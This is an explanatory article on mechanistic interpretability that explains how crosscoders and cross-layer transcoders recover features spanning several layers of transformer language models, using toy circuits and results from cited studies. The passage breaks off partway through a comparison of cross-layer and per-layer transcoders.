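# Cross-layer features and circuits in neural networks, and how credit is attributed across layers

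## What it means for a feature or a circuit to span several layers

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those operations compute. A *feature* is a property that the network represents internally, such as that a passage is in French, and a *circuit* is a set of features and connections that together produce some behaviour. The most common tools analyse one layer at a time, but training can spread one feature over ten layers or split one short computation between two.

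Researchers have built two families of tools to recover components that span several layers. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are sparse dictionaries that share a feature across layers. Other methods split the weights themselves into bundles, each of which may include pieces of many layers. Several quite different arrangements inside a network could count as a feature spanning layers, and whether either family of tools gives an accurate picture depends on which one is meant.

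### The residual stream

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one running vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for one layer in two steps:

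h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between token positions. Each of its several heads computes how strongly one position should draw on the others, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons.

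Because every part adds its output, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything that attention and MLP layers have written so far. No layer overwrites anything. A direction that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20 unless some later part adds its negative. (The two equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each part reads it. For a fixed input that rescaling is roughly a multiplication by one number, so the additive picture survives.)

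### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A stream with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because whatever reads one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. The interference does little harm if features are rare enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the smallest case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

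This is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers find many such neurons, but these can also arise when a network has enough room to represent each thing separately.

If features are overlapping directions, a neuron is the wrong place to look for them, and one needs a way to find the directions. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the stream, or on some other set of activations, at one chosen place. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned vectors, one for each active feature:

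z = ReLU(E·h + b),  ĥ = D·z + c

The training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, the sparsity penalty penalizes activity, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. Ideally, the sparsity penalty would depend on the number of active features, whose average per token is called *L0*. But that count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. An SAE could lower this sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match, so the decoder vectors are usually fixed at length one. Even then, the penalty favors activations that are somewhat too small. Newer designs set the number of active features directly, and according to Barez and colleagues, their users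 commonly keep between 32 and 150 active at once.

The word "feature" can therefore mean either one of the network's own features, if the hypothesis is right, or a unit that a dictionary learns as an estimate of one. The two can differ greatly. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of exactly the right size. In one setting, two popular SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. The test used random directions with none of the structure of real data, so the figure itself probably does not transfer to language models. It does show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

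### Transcoders

An SAE describes what the residual stream contains at one point, but not how the next MLP transforms it. Tracing how a feature before an MLP influences a feature after it requires going through all the MLP's neurons, and because the neurons are nonlinear, that influence varies from input to input. The *per-layer transcoder* (PLT) avoids this by learning to reconstruct the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that it can take the MLP's place. It has the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE.

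Transcoders make it easy to trace how a feature in one layer affects an active feature in a later one. The direct effect through the residual stream is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input. Shi and colleagues warn that the dot product is a property of the transcoders, and describes the network only to the extent that they approximate the MLPs they replace. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this replacement loses. Dunefsky and colleagues, who proposed transcoders for this use, found them as good as SAEs or better on three small models. The team behind Gemma Scope, a large public collection of dictionaries, found them strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of a two-billion-parameter model. Each team may have tuned its training to favour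 the method it knew best.

### Four arrangements that look alike

Suppose a researcher fits a separate dictionary to each layer and finds what seems to be the same feature in eight consecutive layers. At least four explanations are possible.

The feature may *persist*. One layer computes it, and its direction remains in the running sum without later layers adding to it.

Later layers may instead amplify the feature, each reading its direction from the residual stream and writing more of it back. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case, in which a model was given the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A per-layer transcoder reconstructs only what its own layer's MLP adds to the residual stream, so a feature that merely persisted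 would not have produced this path.

A third possibility is *cross-layer superposition*, in which several layers each compute part of the same feature without using one another's results. Together, the layers behave like one wide layer.

The last case is the *multi-step circuit*, in which one layer produces an intermediate feature and a later layer uses it to produce a different one. This can be hard to distinguish from the other cases because the two features often rise together on the same prompts, and a tool that relies on activity may treat them as one. The per-layer transcoders also show this pattern on the Copenhagen prompt, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features continue to reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original network may not do the same.

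Observing a feature's strength at each layer is not enough to tell whether several layers produce it jointly (cross-layer superposition) or one layer produces it and the next amplifies it. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) fitted one dictionary to all the layers of an 18-layer model and saw many features whose strength built up gradually over depth. They note that both explanations fit this pattern equally well, and they call for circuit analysis to decide between them.

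### Why two layers can act as parallel branches

The idea that several layers might compute one feature side by side sounds odd at first, because layers run in sequence. The additive stream is what makes it possible. Leave attention aside, and write M₁ and M₂ for two successive MLPs and h for the stream before them. After both, the stream is

h + M₁(h) + M₂(h + M₁(h))

M₂ sees the original h, with M₁'s output added. If the neurons of M₂ that matter for some feature respond only to what was already in h, the inner M₁(h) makes no difference to them, and for that feature the expression reduces to

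h + M₁(h) + M₂(h)

Two MLP layers running in parallel are equivalent to one MLP with the neurons of both. Lindsey and colleagues describe two layers in sequence as "almost parallel branches", with one extra edge through which the earlier can influence the later. They note that a model with more layers than the computation has steps can spread a single step across several layers, which is a reason to expect networks to do so.

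Nobody seems to have worked out how much capacity a network gains by spreading features across layers. The theory of superposition bounds how many features fit into one representation of a given width. To get a similar bound for features that exist only as a sum over layers, one would first have to define the joint representation. Shi and colleagues looked for a published bound of this kind and found none.

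### Cutting the link: a worked example

A stream with three coordinates, s, m and y, is enough to show the difference between parallel work and a multi-step circuit. The input sets s to the number of conditions, out of two, that hold (0, 1 or 2), and m and y start at zero. The network has to end with y = 1 when exactly one condition holds and y = 0 otherwise. One ReLU neuron that reads s cannot do this, because its output can only rise or only fall as s grows, while the target rises and then falls. Two neurons can, and with one in each of two layers, there are at least two ways to arrange them.

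In the parallel arrangement, layer 1 adds ReLU(s) to y, and layer 2 adds −2·ReLU(s − 1) to y. Both neurons read s, and neither reads the other's output. For s = 2, layer 1 contributes 2 and layer 2 contributes −2, so their sum is 0.

In the multi-step arrangement, layer 1 adds ReLU(s − 1) to m, so m is 1 only when both conditions hold. Layer 2 then adds ReLU(s − 2m) to y. When s = 2, m is 1, so layer 2 adds ReLU(2 − 2) = 0.

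Now cut the link between the layers. Layer 1 still writes to the stream, and its output still counts towards the final result, but layer 2 receives the stream as it was before layer 1 acted, with m and y at zero. The final value of y is then:

| s | Parallel, intact | Parallel, link cut | Multi-step, intact | Multi-step, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
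| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The parallel arrangement does not notice. The multi-step arrangement stops detecting "exactly one" and merely counts.

Deleting layer 1's output altogether, the more familiar experiment, would not have distinguished the two circuits, because both fail without it. The parallel circuit then gives 0, 0 and −2, and the multi-step circuit gives 0, 1 and 2. A test on a real network has to remove only the handoff from layer 1 to layer 2 and keep layer 1's direct contribution to the output. It also has to include inputs on which the intermediate feature is active. The only such input in the example is s = 2, so a researcher who tested only s = 0 and s = 1 would have concluded that the handoff did nothing.

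A persistent feature survives the cut, since layer 2 had no part in it. For an amplified feature, the result depends on how much layer 2 adds. If layer 1 writes 1 into y, and layer 2 reads y and adds half its value, the intact network ends with 1.5 and the cut one with 1. The feature is weaker but still the same feature. If layer 2 instead added nine times the value, the results would be 10 and 1. If some later neuron needed at least 5 to respond, cutting the link would then abolish the behaviour, just as it does in a multi-step circuit. The cut alone therefore can't always distinguish strong amplification from a second step.

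A second diagnostic is to compare the direction that the earlier layer writes with the direction of the final feature. In the parallel arrangement and in amplification, layer 1 writes along y, the direction in which the answer appears. In the multi-step arrangement, layer 1 writes along m, which is perpendicular to y, and layer 2 converts the signal along m into one along y. If the earlier layer writes in a subspace largely separate from the final feature, and the later layer depends on that output, this is good evidence of an intermediate step.

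This is not proof, because networks also move features around. Lindsey and colleagues looked at features present both in the residual stream before an MLP and in that MLP's output. The directions before and after were only weakly similar, with a lot of variation, which the team interprets as MLPs relaying many features along a new axis without otherwise changing them. A relayed feature would fail the direction comparison and might also fail the cut, even though no new concept has formed. Another test is whether the two candidates are active on the same inputs. A relayed feature is active on the same inputs as the original, whereas in the example m is active only at s = 2 and y only at s = 1. Real intermediate features will rarely be this easy to distinguish, since they tend to share many inputs with the features they produce.

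The link between the layers can be cut cleanly in the toy model because it carries a single number. In a language model, layer 2 uses layer 1's output for many unrelated purposes, so the experimenter has to remove only the part that concerns the feature in question. That requires already knowing roughly which directions to remove.

### What separate dictionaries make of a lasting feature

Fitting a separate dictionary at every layer and working out the relations afterwards duplicates features that last across layers and complicates the causal graph. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream by layer L. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, say by a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three are still there at layer L+4. A separate SAE at each of the five layers finds features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3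 three times, which makes 13 features. The causal graph has ten arrows that only record a feature's survival from one layer to the next, and four more for the computation, since both of the layers that build feature 3 draw on features 1 and 2. A description that treated each lasting feature as one object would have three features, with arrows from 1 and 2 to 3.

The count of 13 is for dictionaries on the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders repeat less when a feature merely persists, because an MLP's output does not include directions that the MLP does not add to. They would still list feature 3 twice, once at each layer that computes it, and they list an amplified feature again at every layer that amplifies it. This repetition also makes it harder to trace a feature to its origin, because the trace stops if the dictionary at one layer lacks its copy of the feature. Ameisen and colleagues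 call this failure "chain-breaking".

Researchers could in principle merge the duplicates after training, for instance by grouping features that are active on the same inputs, but dictionary training has a large random element. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when it is retrained from a different random start, so two dictionaries at neighbouring layers may divide even identical content into different features. The toy network shows a second problem, which matching cannot fix. In its parallel arrangement, the coordinate y holds 0, 1 or 2 after layer 1. A dictionary fitted at that point would find a feature that counts conditions, but the finished network has no such feature along y. The count is half of a computation and makes sense only together with what layer 2 adds.

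The obvious remedy is to fit one dictionary to several layers together, but Lindsey and colleagues say that the simpler causal story it yields "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Although three features are easier to read than 13, the original network built feature 3 in two places. A tool that tends to merge things may also merge ones that should stay separate, such as m and y in the multi-step arrangement.

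Any method for finding components across layers therefore has to determine which parts of the network belong to one component and how much of that component's effect to credit to each layer. Grouping the parts means deciding whether the pieces in different layers are shares of a single feature or steps from one feature to another. Assigning credit is already awkward in the toy network. When both conditions hold, layer 1 in the parallel arrangement raises y to 2, away from the right answer, and layer 2 brings it back to 0. In the multi-step arrangement, layer 1 writes nothing into y, but y is wrong without it.

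## Crosscoders: one feature fitted to many layers at once

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary fitted to several layers of a network at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in October 2024 as a generalisation of the SAE and the transcoder. Each feature has one activation per token, shared across all the layers, and a separate decoder vector for each layer. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, but here all the layers belong to one model.

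### One activation, many decoders

Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the residual stream at each of L layers, all at the same token position. Every layer has its own encoder matrix E. The crosscoder adds up the outputs of all the encoders and applies the ReLU once, to the sum:

z = ReLU(E₁·h₁ + E₂·h₂ + … + E_L·h_L + b)

Every layer also has its own decoder matrix D, which rebuilds that layer's stream from the shared list of activations z:

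ĥₗ = Dₗ·z + cₗ

The training loss adds the reconstruction errors of all the layers to a sparsity penalty. Writing dᵢₗ for the decoder vector of feature i at layer l, it is

loss = Σₗ ‖hₗ − ĥₗ‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ·(‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ_L‖)

The penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder lengths, so the lengths can vary instead of being fixed at one as in most SAEs. (Adding up the lengths, as here, is one of two natural choices, and it affects how features spread over layers.)

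Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of length 0.1, 1 and 0.6 at three layers. On a token where its activation is 2, it contributes vectors of length 0.2, 2 and 1.2 to the three reconstructions, and its penalty is 2 × (0.1 + 1 + 0.6) × λ = 3.4λ. On a token where its activation is 1, all of these values halve. The proportions between layers stay the same because a single activation scales all three vectors. Using a crosscoder therefore means assuming that a feature has the same relative strengths across layers every time it occurs.

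### Same inputs or same direction

In a crosscoder, something at layer 4 and something at layer 12 count as the same feature if both are present on the same inputs. The feature's decoder vectors at the two layers may point in unrelated directions.

Earlier work identified a feature across layers by its direction. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, treating the vector at each layer as a separate example. Each dictionary element therefore has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, this was the first attempt to follow features across layers without choosing the features in advance.

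For each element, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest activations at every layer and plotted the averages against depth, which gave fairly smooth curves. One element responded to every sense of the word "left" at layer 0, mostly to the verb meaning "departed" at layer 2, and only to that verb by layer 4. A simple classifier using only this element's activation at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5, where F1 combines precision and recall and 100 is perfect. A version of BERT that the team trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3.

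The two criteria give different answers for another example from Yun and colleagues. At layer 8, one element responds to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". At layers 4 and 6, the same direction responds to brackets and numbers in general. They describe this as a single element that develops gradually. By the crosscoder's criterion, these are different features, because they are active on different inputs. I would not call either answer wrong, but the crosscoder's fits better with a multi-step circuit, in which the network first detects brackets and numbers and then uses them to detect a conversion.

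Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, updated the one-direction approach by training a single SAE on all the layers of a model, and did this for several public models. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones. Over many tokens, a typical feature was active at many layers, but on any one token it was often active at only one, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in the layers where a feature was active was about a hundred times greater over many tokens than within a single token.

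Features that change direction as they move through the network could explain part of this, since a dictionary with fixed directions would stop detecting them. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first applying a learned transformation that brings each layer closer to the coordinates of the last layer, and the results stayed much the same. The transformation corrects only for changes that all features share, so individual features may still turn differently. But turning alone would not make the layer where a feature is active vary from token to token. If that variation is real, it is a problem for crosscoders, whose features have the same profile over depth for every token.

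### What each variant may read and write

The basic crosscoder is *acausal*, meaning that a feature's activation can depend on any layer, including layers later than the one it helps reconstruct. Other variants restrict which layers the encoder reads from or the decoders write to.

| Variant | The encoder reads | The decoders reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers | The same layers |
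| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the network computes from that point on |
| Locally masked | A window of K adjacent layers | The same window |
| Pre/post-MLP | The stream before one MLP | That stream and the MLP's output |

An ordinary SAE is a locally masked crosscoder with a window of one layer. The cross-layer transcoder is strictly causal because each feature reads the residual stream before one MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

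The acausal version is adequate for cataloguing what the stream contains but is a poor basis for causal claims, because a feature that helps reconstruct layer 3 may get its activation from layer 15, which the network has not yet computed when layer 3 runs. A weakly causal feature originates at a definite layer. If a feature that reads layer 10 responds to what a layer-1 feature writes there, a researcher can trace the link directly to layer 1 without passing through eight intermediate copies.

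Lindsey and colleagues point out that strictly causal crosscoders cannot capture what attention layers compute. A crosscoder reads only one token position, so it misses the information attention brings in from other positions. They were considering options including treating the attention pattern on each prompt as fixed, which makes the rest of the attention layer's computation linear, and using weakly causal features for attention outputs.

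### One dictionary against eighteen

To test whether layers share enough structure to justify a joint dictionary, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of their model and, for comparison, a separate SAE for each layer. Before training, they normalised each layer's activations so that layers with large activations would not dominate the loss.

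With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than separate SAEs trained on each of the 18 layers. But a crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder vector for each feature at every layer, so training one with F features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with F features each. The SAEs did better when both methods used the same amount of computation, and in the largest training runs the crosscoder needed about twice as much to match them.

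The crosscoder's advantage is largest when measured by the number of features active across the whole model. For a given reconstruction error, it needed far fewer than the 18 SAEs combined, partly because separate SAEs learn duplicates of the same feature. The comparison shows that the layers have a lot of linearly correlated content, but features persisting from layer to layer would produce that on their own, so it doesn't establish whether several layers compute any of the content jointly.

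Lindsey and colleagues hoped that restricting a crosscoder to a window of K layers would give most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute, but the loss changed roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. If most features had spanned about four layers, for example, the gains should have levelled off near K = 4. The weakly causal crosscoder was slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs and slightly more so than the acausal crosscoder, though it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one for the same performance. The team thought that code designed for sparse activations might make it more compute-efficient than the SAEs.

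They present all these results as preliminary, like those shown at a lab meeting. They did not systematically measure how interpretable the features were, and report only their impression that the features were about as interpretable as SAE features.

### Locating a feature by its decoder lengths

The length of a feature's decoder vector can vary from layer to layer, so plotting it against depth gives a first estimate of where the feature is located. Lindsey and colleagues did this for 50 randomly chosen features, rescaling each feature's lengths so that the largest was 1. For most features, the length peaked at one layer and declined on both sides. The decline was sometimes abrupt but often gradual, and many features had substantial decoder vectors at most or all of the 18 layers.

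Cross-layer superposition and amplification can produce the same gradual rise. Take three layers that write to one coordinate y, and an input that contains a feature with strength x. In cross-layer superposition, each layer reads x from the original input and adds x to y, so that y is x, then 2x, then 3x. In amplification, layer 1 adds x, layer 2 reads y and adds its full value again, and layer 3 reads y and adds half its value, which gives the same sequence.

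The two networks have identical values of y after every layer, on every input. A crosscoder is fitted only to such values, so it can't distinguish the networks, however much data or training it gets. Cutting the links between the layers would distinguish them. The first network would still end with 3x, but the second would end with x, because layers 2 and 3 would have nothing to amplify.

A gradual profile can also be an average of abrupt ones. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 once it appears, but the network writes it at layer 5 on half of the inputs and at layer 10 on the other half. A crosscoder that gives it an activation of 1 in both cases has only one decoder length per layer. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the lengths that minimise the squared error are 0 before layer 5, 0.5 from layer 5 to layer 9, and 1 from layer 10 on. The profile rises in two steps, although the feature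 never has strength 0.5 on any input. The token-to-token variation that Lawson and colleagues found makes this a real possibility.

The decline after the peak may also have a simple explanation. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in the models they studied. If each layer is normalised separately, a feature that persists at constant strength makes up a smaller share of each later layer, so its decoder vectors shrink even if no layer removes any of it. Yun and colleagues similarly attributed the decline in their own curves to the many new features that join at later layers.

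### Drifting directions

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions of each feature's decoder vectors from layer to layer. Some features kept a fairly stable direction wherever they were strong, some changed direction at about the same rate as they changed strength, and some persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 features, most directions were far more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong.

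A feature that the network simply passes along keeps its direction. These features change direction across layers, so the team concludes that the network does more than pass them along. Later layers must be writing something on the same inputs.

The layers covered by one crosscoder feature may be writing different features. Suppose layer 3 writes a direction p for Copenhagen, and layer 8 reads it and adds a perpendicular direction q of the same length for Denmark. Because a crosscoder identifies features by the inputs on which they are active, it can fit both with a single feature if the two nearly always occur together in the training data. The decoder vector is then p up to layer 7 and p + q from layer 8 on, so it turns by 45 degrees and grows by about 40%. On a plot, this looks like one feature that drifts and strengthens, even though layer 8 has computed a second feature from the first.

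### Before and after one MLP

The pre/post-MLP variant is used to study only what a single MLP adds. Its features are computed from the residual stream before the MLP, but their decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues plotted how each feature's decoder length was divided between the two and found three clear groups: features present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both.

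Features found only in the output may be newly computed. One such feature was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for individual words of that kind in specific contexts. The team often saw specific features feeding a more abstract one, though this evidence is anecdotal.

The features in both places are those the MLP reads and then writes again. This is consistent with amplification, relaying along a new axis, or cross-layer superposition, in which an earlier layer has written part of a feature and this MLP supplies the rest. The method can identify likely second steps at one MLP, but it cannot tell the other arrangements apart. Following a feature through the network would require repeating the method at every layer.

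### Features that write to eight layers and read from two

Decoder lengths describe where a feature writes. To measure which layers its activation depends on, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained acausal crosscoders on eight places in the middle layers of each of four public models. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, with an average of 64 active at a time. For each feature, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time to zero and recorded the relative change in the feature's activation. Functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest, and it ranges from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally. Norm coherence is the same ratio for the decoder lengths.

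On Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, meaning that the features wrote almost evenly to all eight layers. The average functional coherence was about 2, meaning that their activations depended on the equivalent of two layers. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, and that decoder lengths hide this failure.

The warning about decoder lengths is well founded, but the measurement does not fully support the conclusion. A feature that persists through eight layers can be detected at any of them, so an encoder may need to read only one or two. Weakly causal crosscoders have a functional coherence of exactly 1 by design, yet their features can span the whole model. The even spread of decoder lengths may also be partly due to the training method. Demou and colleagues fix the number of active features and do not penalize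 decoder length, so their training does not discourage a feature from writing to extra layers.

They also propose a remedy in two parts. The first forces the encoder and decoder weights of all layers to share a common low-dimensional structure. The second hides each layer from the encoder at random during training, with a probability of 5%, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Only the combination raised functional coherence, roughly doubling it. The team then tested how well individual features could sort texts into known categories, such as topics or programming languages. Average F1 scores over six such tasks were:

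| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared structure | Shared structure and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder does badly at sorting texts on three of the four models, and its reconstructions are worse than the SAEs' on all four. But the best sorting scores come from the version with shared structure alone, which did not raise functional coherence. Hiding layers raised functional coherence but lowered the scores. Dependence on more layers therefore does not seem to be what makes these features better at sorting texts.

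Hiding layers from the encoder also rewards features that it can recognise from several layers, so the dictionary will favour persistent features whether or not they are typical of the network. However, on Gemma2-2B, a language model acting as judge classed 3,319 of the full method's features as meaningful concepts, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. Each result comes from a single training run.

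### Does one layer's reconstruction lead to the next?

A crosscoder learns to match the activations at every layer, but its loss never checks whether the network would turn its reconstruction of one layer into its reconstruction of the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this gap to measure how much a crosscoder leaves unexplained. Write f for the computation that takes the network from layer l − 1 to layer l. The error to be bounded is

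‖f(D₍ₗ₋₁₎·z) − Dₗ·z‖

(with the constant terms set to zero). If this is small at every layer, the errors can be combined across layers into a mathematical guarantee about the whole model's performance. The team obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model.

Features interact inside the MLP. The experiments used a crosscoder with 1,536 features, fitted to 17 places in a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories. The feature that contributed most to a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total on average. Keeping only that feature, chosen separately for every neuron and token, left the second layer's reconstruction with 10% of its usefulness to the model. Adding a penalty on these interactions raised the figure to 63%. A standard crosscoder may give a good list of what is present at each layer and still show little about how the MLP combines it.

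How well the crosscoder's features reconstructed the activations also varied with depth. In the first layer, substituting the reconstruction for the real activations preserved more than 90% of the performance that could have been lost. In the last layer, it preserved 13%. This crosscoder was small for the number of places it had to cover, so a larger one might do better. An average over layers would have hidden this difference, and a feature's decoder vector at a badly reconstructed layer is weak evidence about what the network does there.

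### Crosscoders for Gemma 3

The largest public set of crosscoders is in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. It includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The crosscoders have between 64,000 and a million features, and each covers four layers of the residual stream, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

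Using only four layers makes training feasible, since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, but it shows only roughly where in the network a feature forms. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53. If a feature first appears at layer 31, the network may have built it in a single layer or across as many as fifteen.

To save more computation, McDougall and colleagues started each crosscoder from features of SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Joining the SAEs together produced many near-copies of the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, for each feature they chose, excluded the features in later layers that best matched its direction. The decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, which the team takes as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations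 to the features a crosscoder learns. The similarity may also be a result of the starting values themselves, and training a crosscoder from random values would help to test this. Because the team identified copies by direction, a feature whose direction changed sharply between two of the four layers could have been included twice.

McDougall and colleagues did not analyse how these crosscoders' features spread across layers. Their list of open problems includes whether persistent features can be matched across neighbouring layers and how multi-layer dictionaries might help.

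## Cross-layer transcoders: features that read at one layer and write to many

A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) reconstructs the outputs of a network's MLPs, so it can replace them while the rest of the network runs as usual. A crosscoder instead identifies the features in the residual stream at each layer, but does not show how the network computes them. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic based their circuit-tracing method on the CLT. They applied it to 18L, an 18-layer research model, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

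### One encoder and a triangle of decoders

Every CLT feature belongs to one layer. Its encoder reads the residual stream just before that layer's MLP, and its decoders write to the reconstructed output of that MLP and of every later one. If hₗ is the stream before the MLP at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ·hₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and turns it into zero otherwise:

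JumpReLU(x) = x if x > θ, and 0 if x ≤ θ

JumpReLU removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it sets an input of 0.3 to 0 and leaves an input of 0.8 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU could also set the 0.3 to 0 if the encoder first subtracted 0.5, but that would reduce the 0.8 to 0.3.

The reconstruction of an MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of its own layer and of all earlier layers. Write D₁₃ for the decoder matrix through which layer-1 features write to layer 3. The reconstruction at layer 3 is

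m̂₃ = D₁₃·z₁ + D₂₃·z₂ + D₃₃·z₃

The sum has one term at layer 1, two at layer 2 and so on, so the decoder matrices form a triangle when laid out in a grid. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have only the matrices on the diagonal. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that depends on each feature's activation and the combined length of its decoder vectors.

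Because a CLT reconstructs only what the MLPs add, a feature that persists in the stream needs no decoder vectors at later layers. A long decoder vector at layer 8 means that the MLP at layer 8 tends to write something whenever the feature is active, but it does not show which part of the MLP's input caused the write. The discussion of crosscoders described two three-layer networks, one in which every layer independently adds x to the coordinate y, and one in which layers 2 and 3 amplify what layer 1 wrote. Every MLP outputs x in both networks, so a single CLT feature that reads x at layer 1 and writes with length 1 to all three layers perfectly reconstructs the MLP outputs of either network.

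A CLT has many more weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For a network with L layers, it has L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders have L. Its decoders therefore have (L + 1)/2 times as many weights, though its encoders are the same size. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers and 153 decoder matrices, nine times as many as the per-layer version. Counting the encoders too, it has five times as many weights. In a 40-layer model, the CLT's decoders would have about twenty times as many weights as the per-layer decoders.

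### Running the network on its reconstructions

The *replacement model* is the original network with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction and the attention layers left unchanged. Running it is a demanding test of the CLT because the CLT was trained on the original network's activations. In the replacement model, a feature at layer 10 reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of all the earlier reconstructions.

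With the largest CLT for 18L, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled the prompts at random from a public dataset but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Requiring correct predictions removes the original model's mistakes, which might be harder for a replacement to copy. The confidence limit removes the easiest tokens, where agreement would probably be higher. The match rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

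The same CLT had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88, or about five active features per layer. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, had nearly twice the error (21.7%), even though it had three times as many features (30 million) and more of them were active at once (an L0 of 235).

To study a single prompt, the team uses a *local replacement model*. It adds back each MLP's error term (the difference between its real output and the reconstruction) and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original network. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. This is no evidence for the CLT, since even a bad dictionary would match, because the error terms make up for whatever its features miss. A more useful measure is how much of the output one can trace to features and how much to the error terms,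 which are unexplained.

### The comparison with per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders on 18L with the same total of 10 million features, and drew an attribution graph with each dictionary for the same prompts. They give three pairs of numbers:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen: | 2.3 | 3.7 |
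| Replacement score | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.80 | 0.78 |

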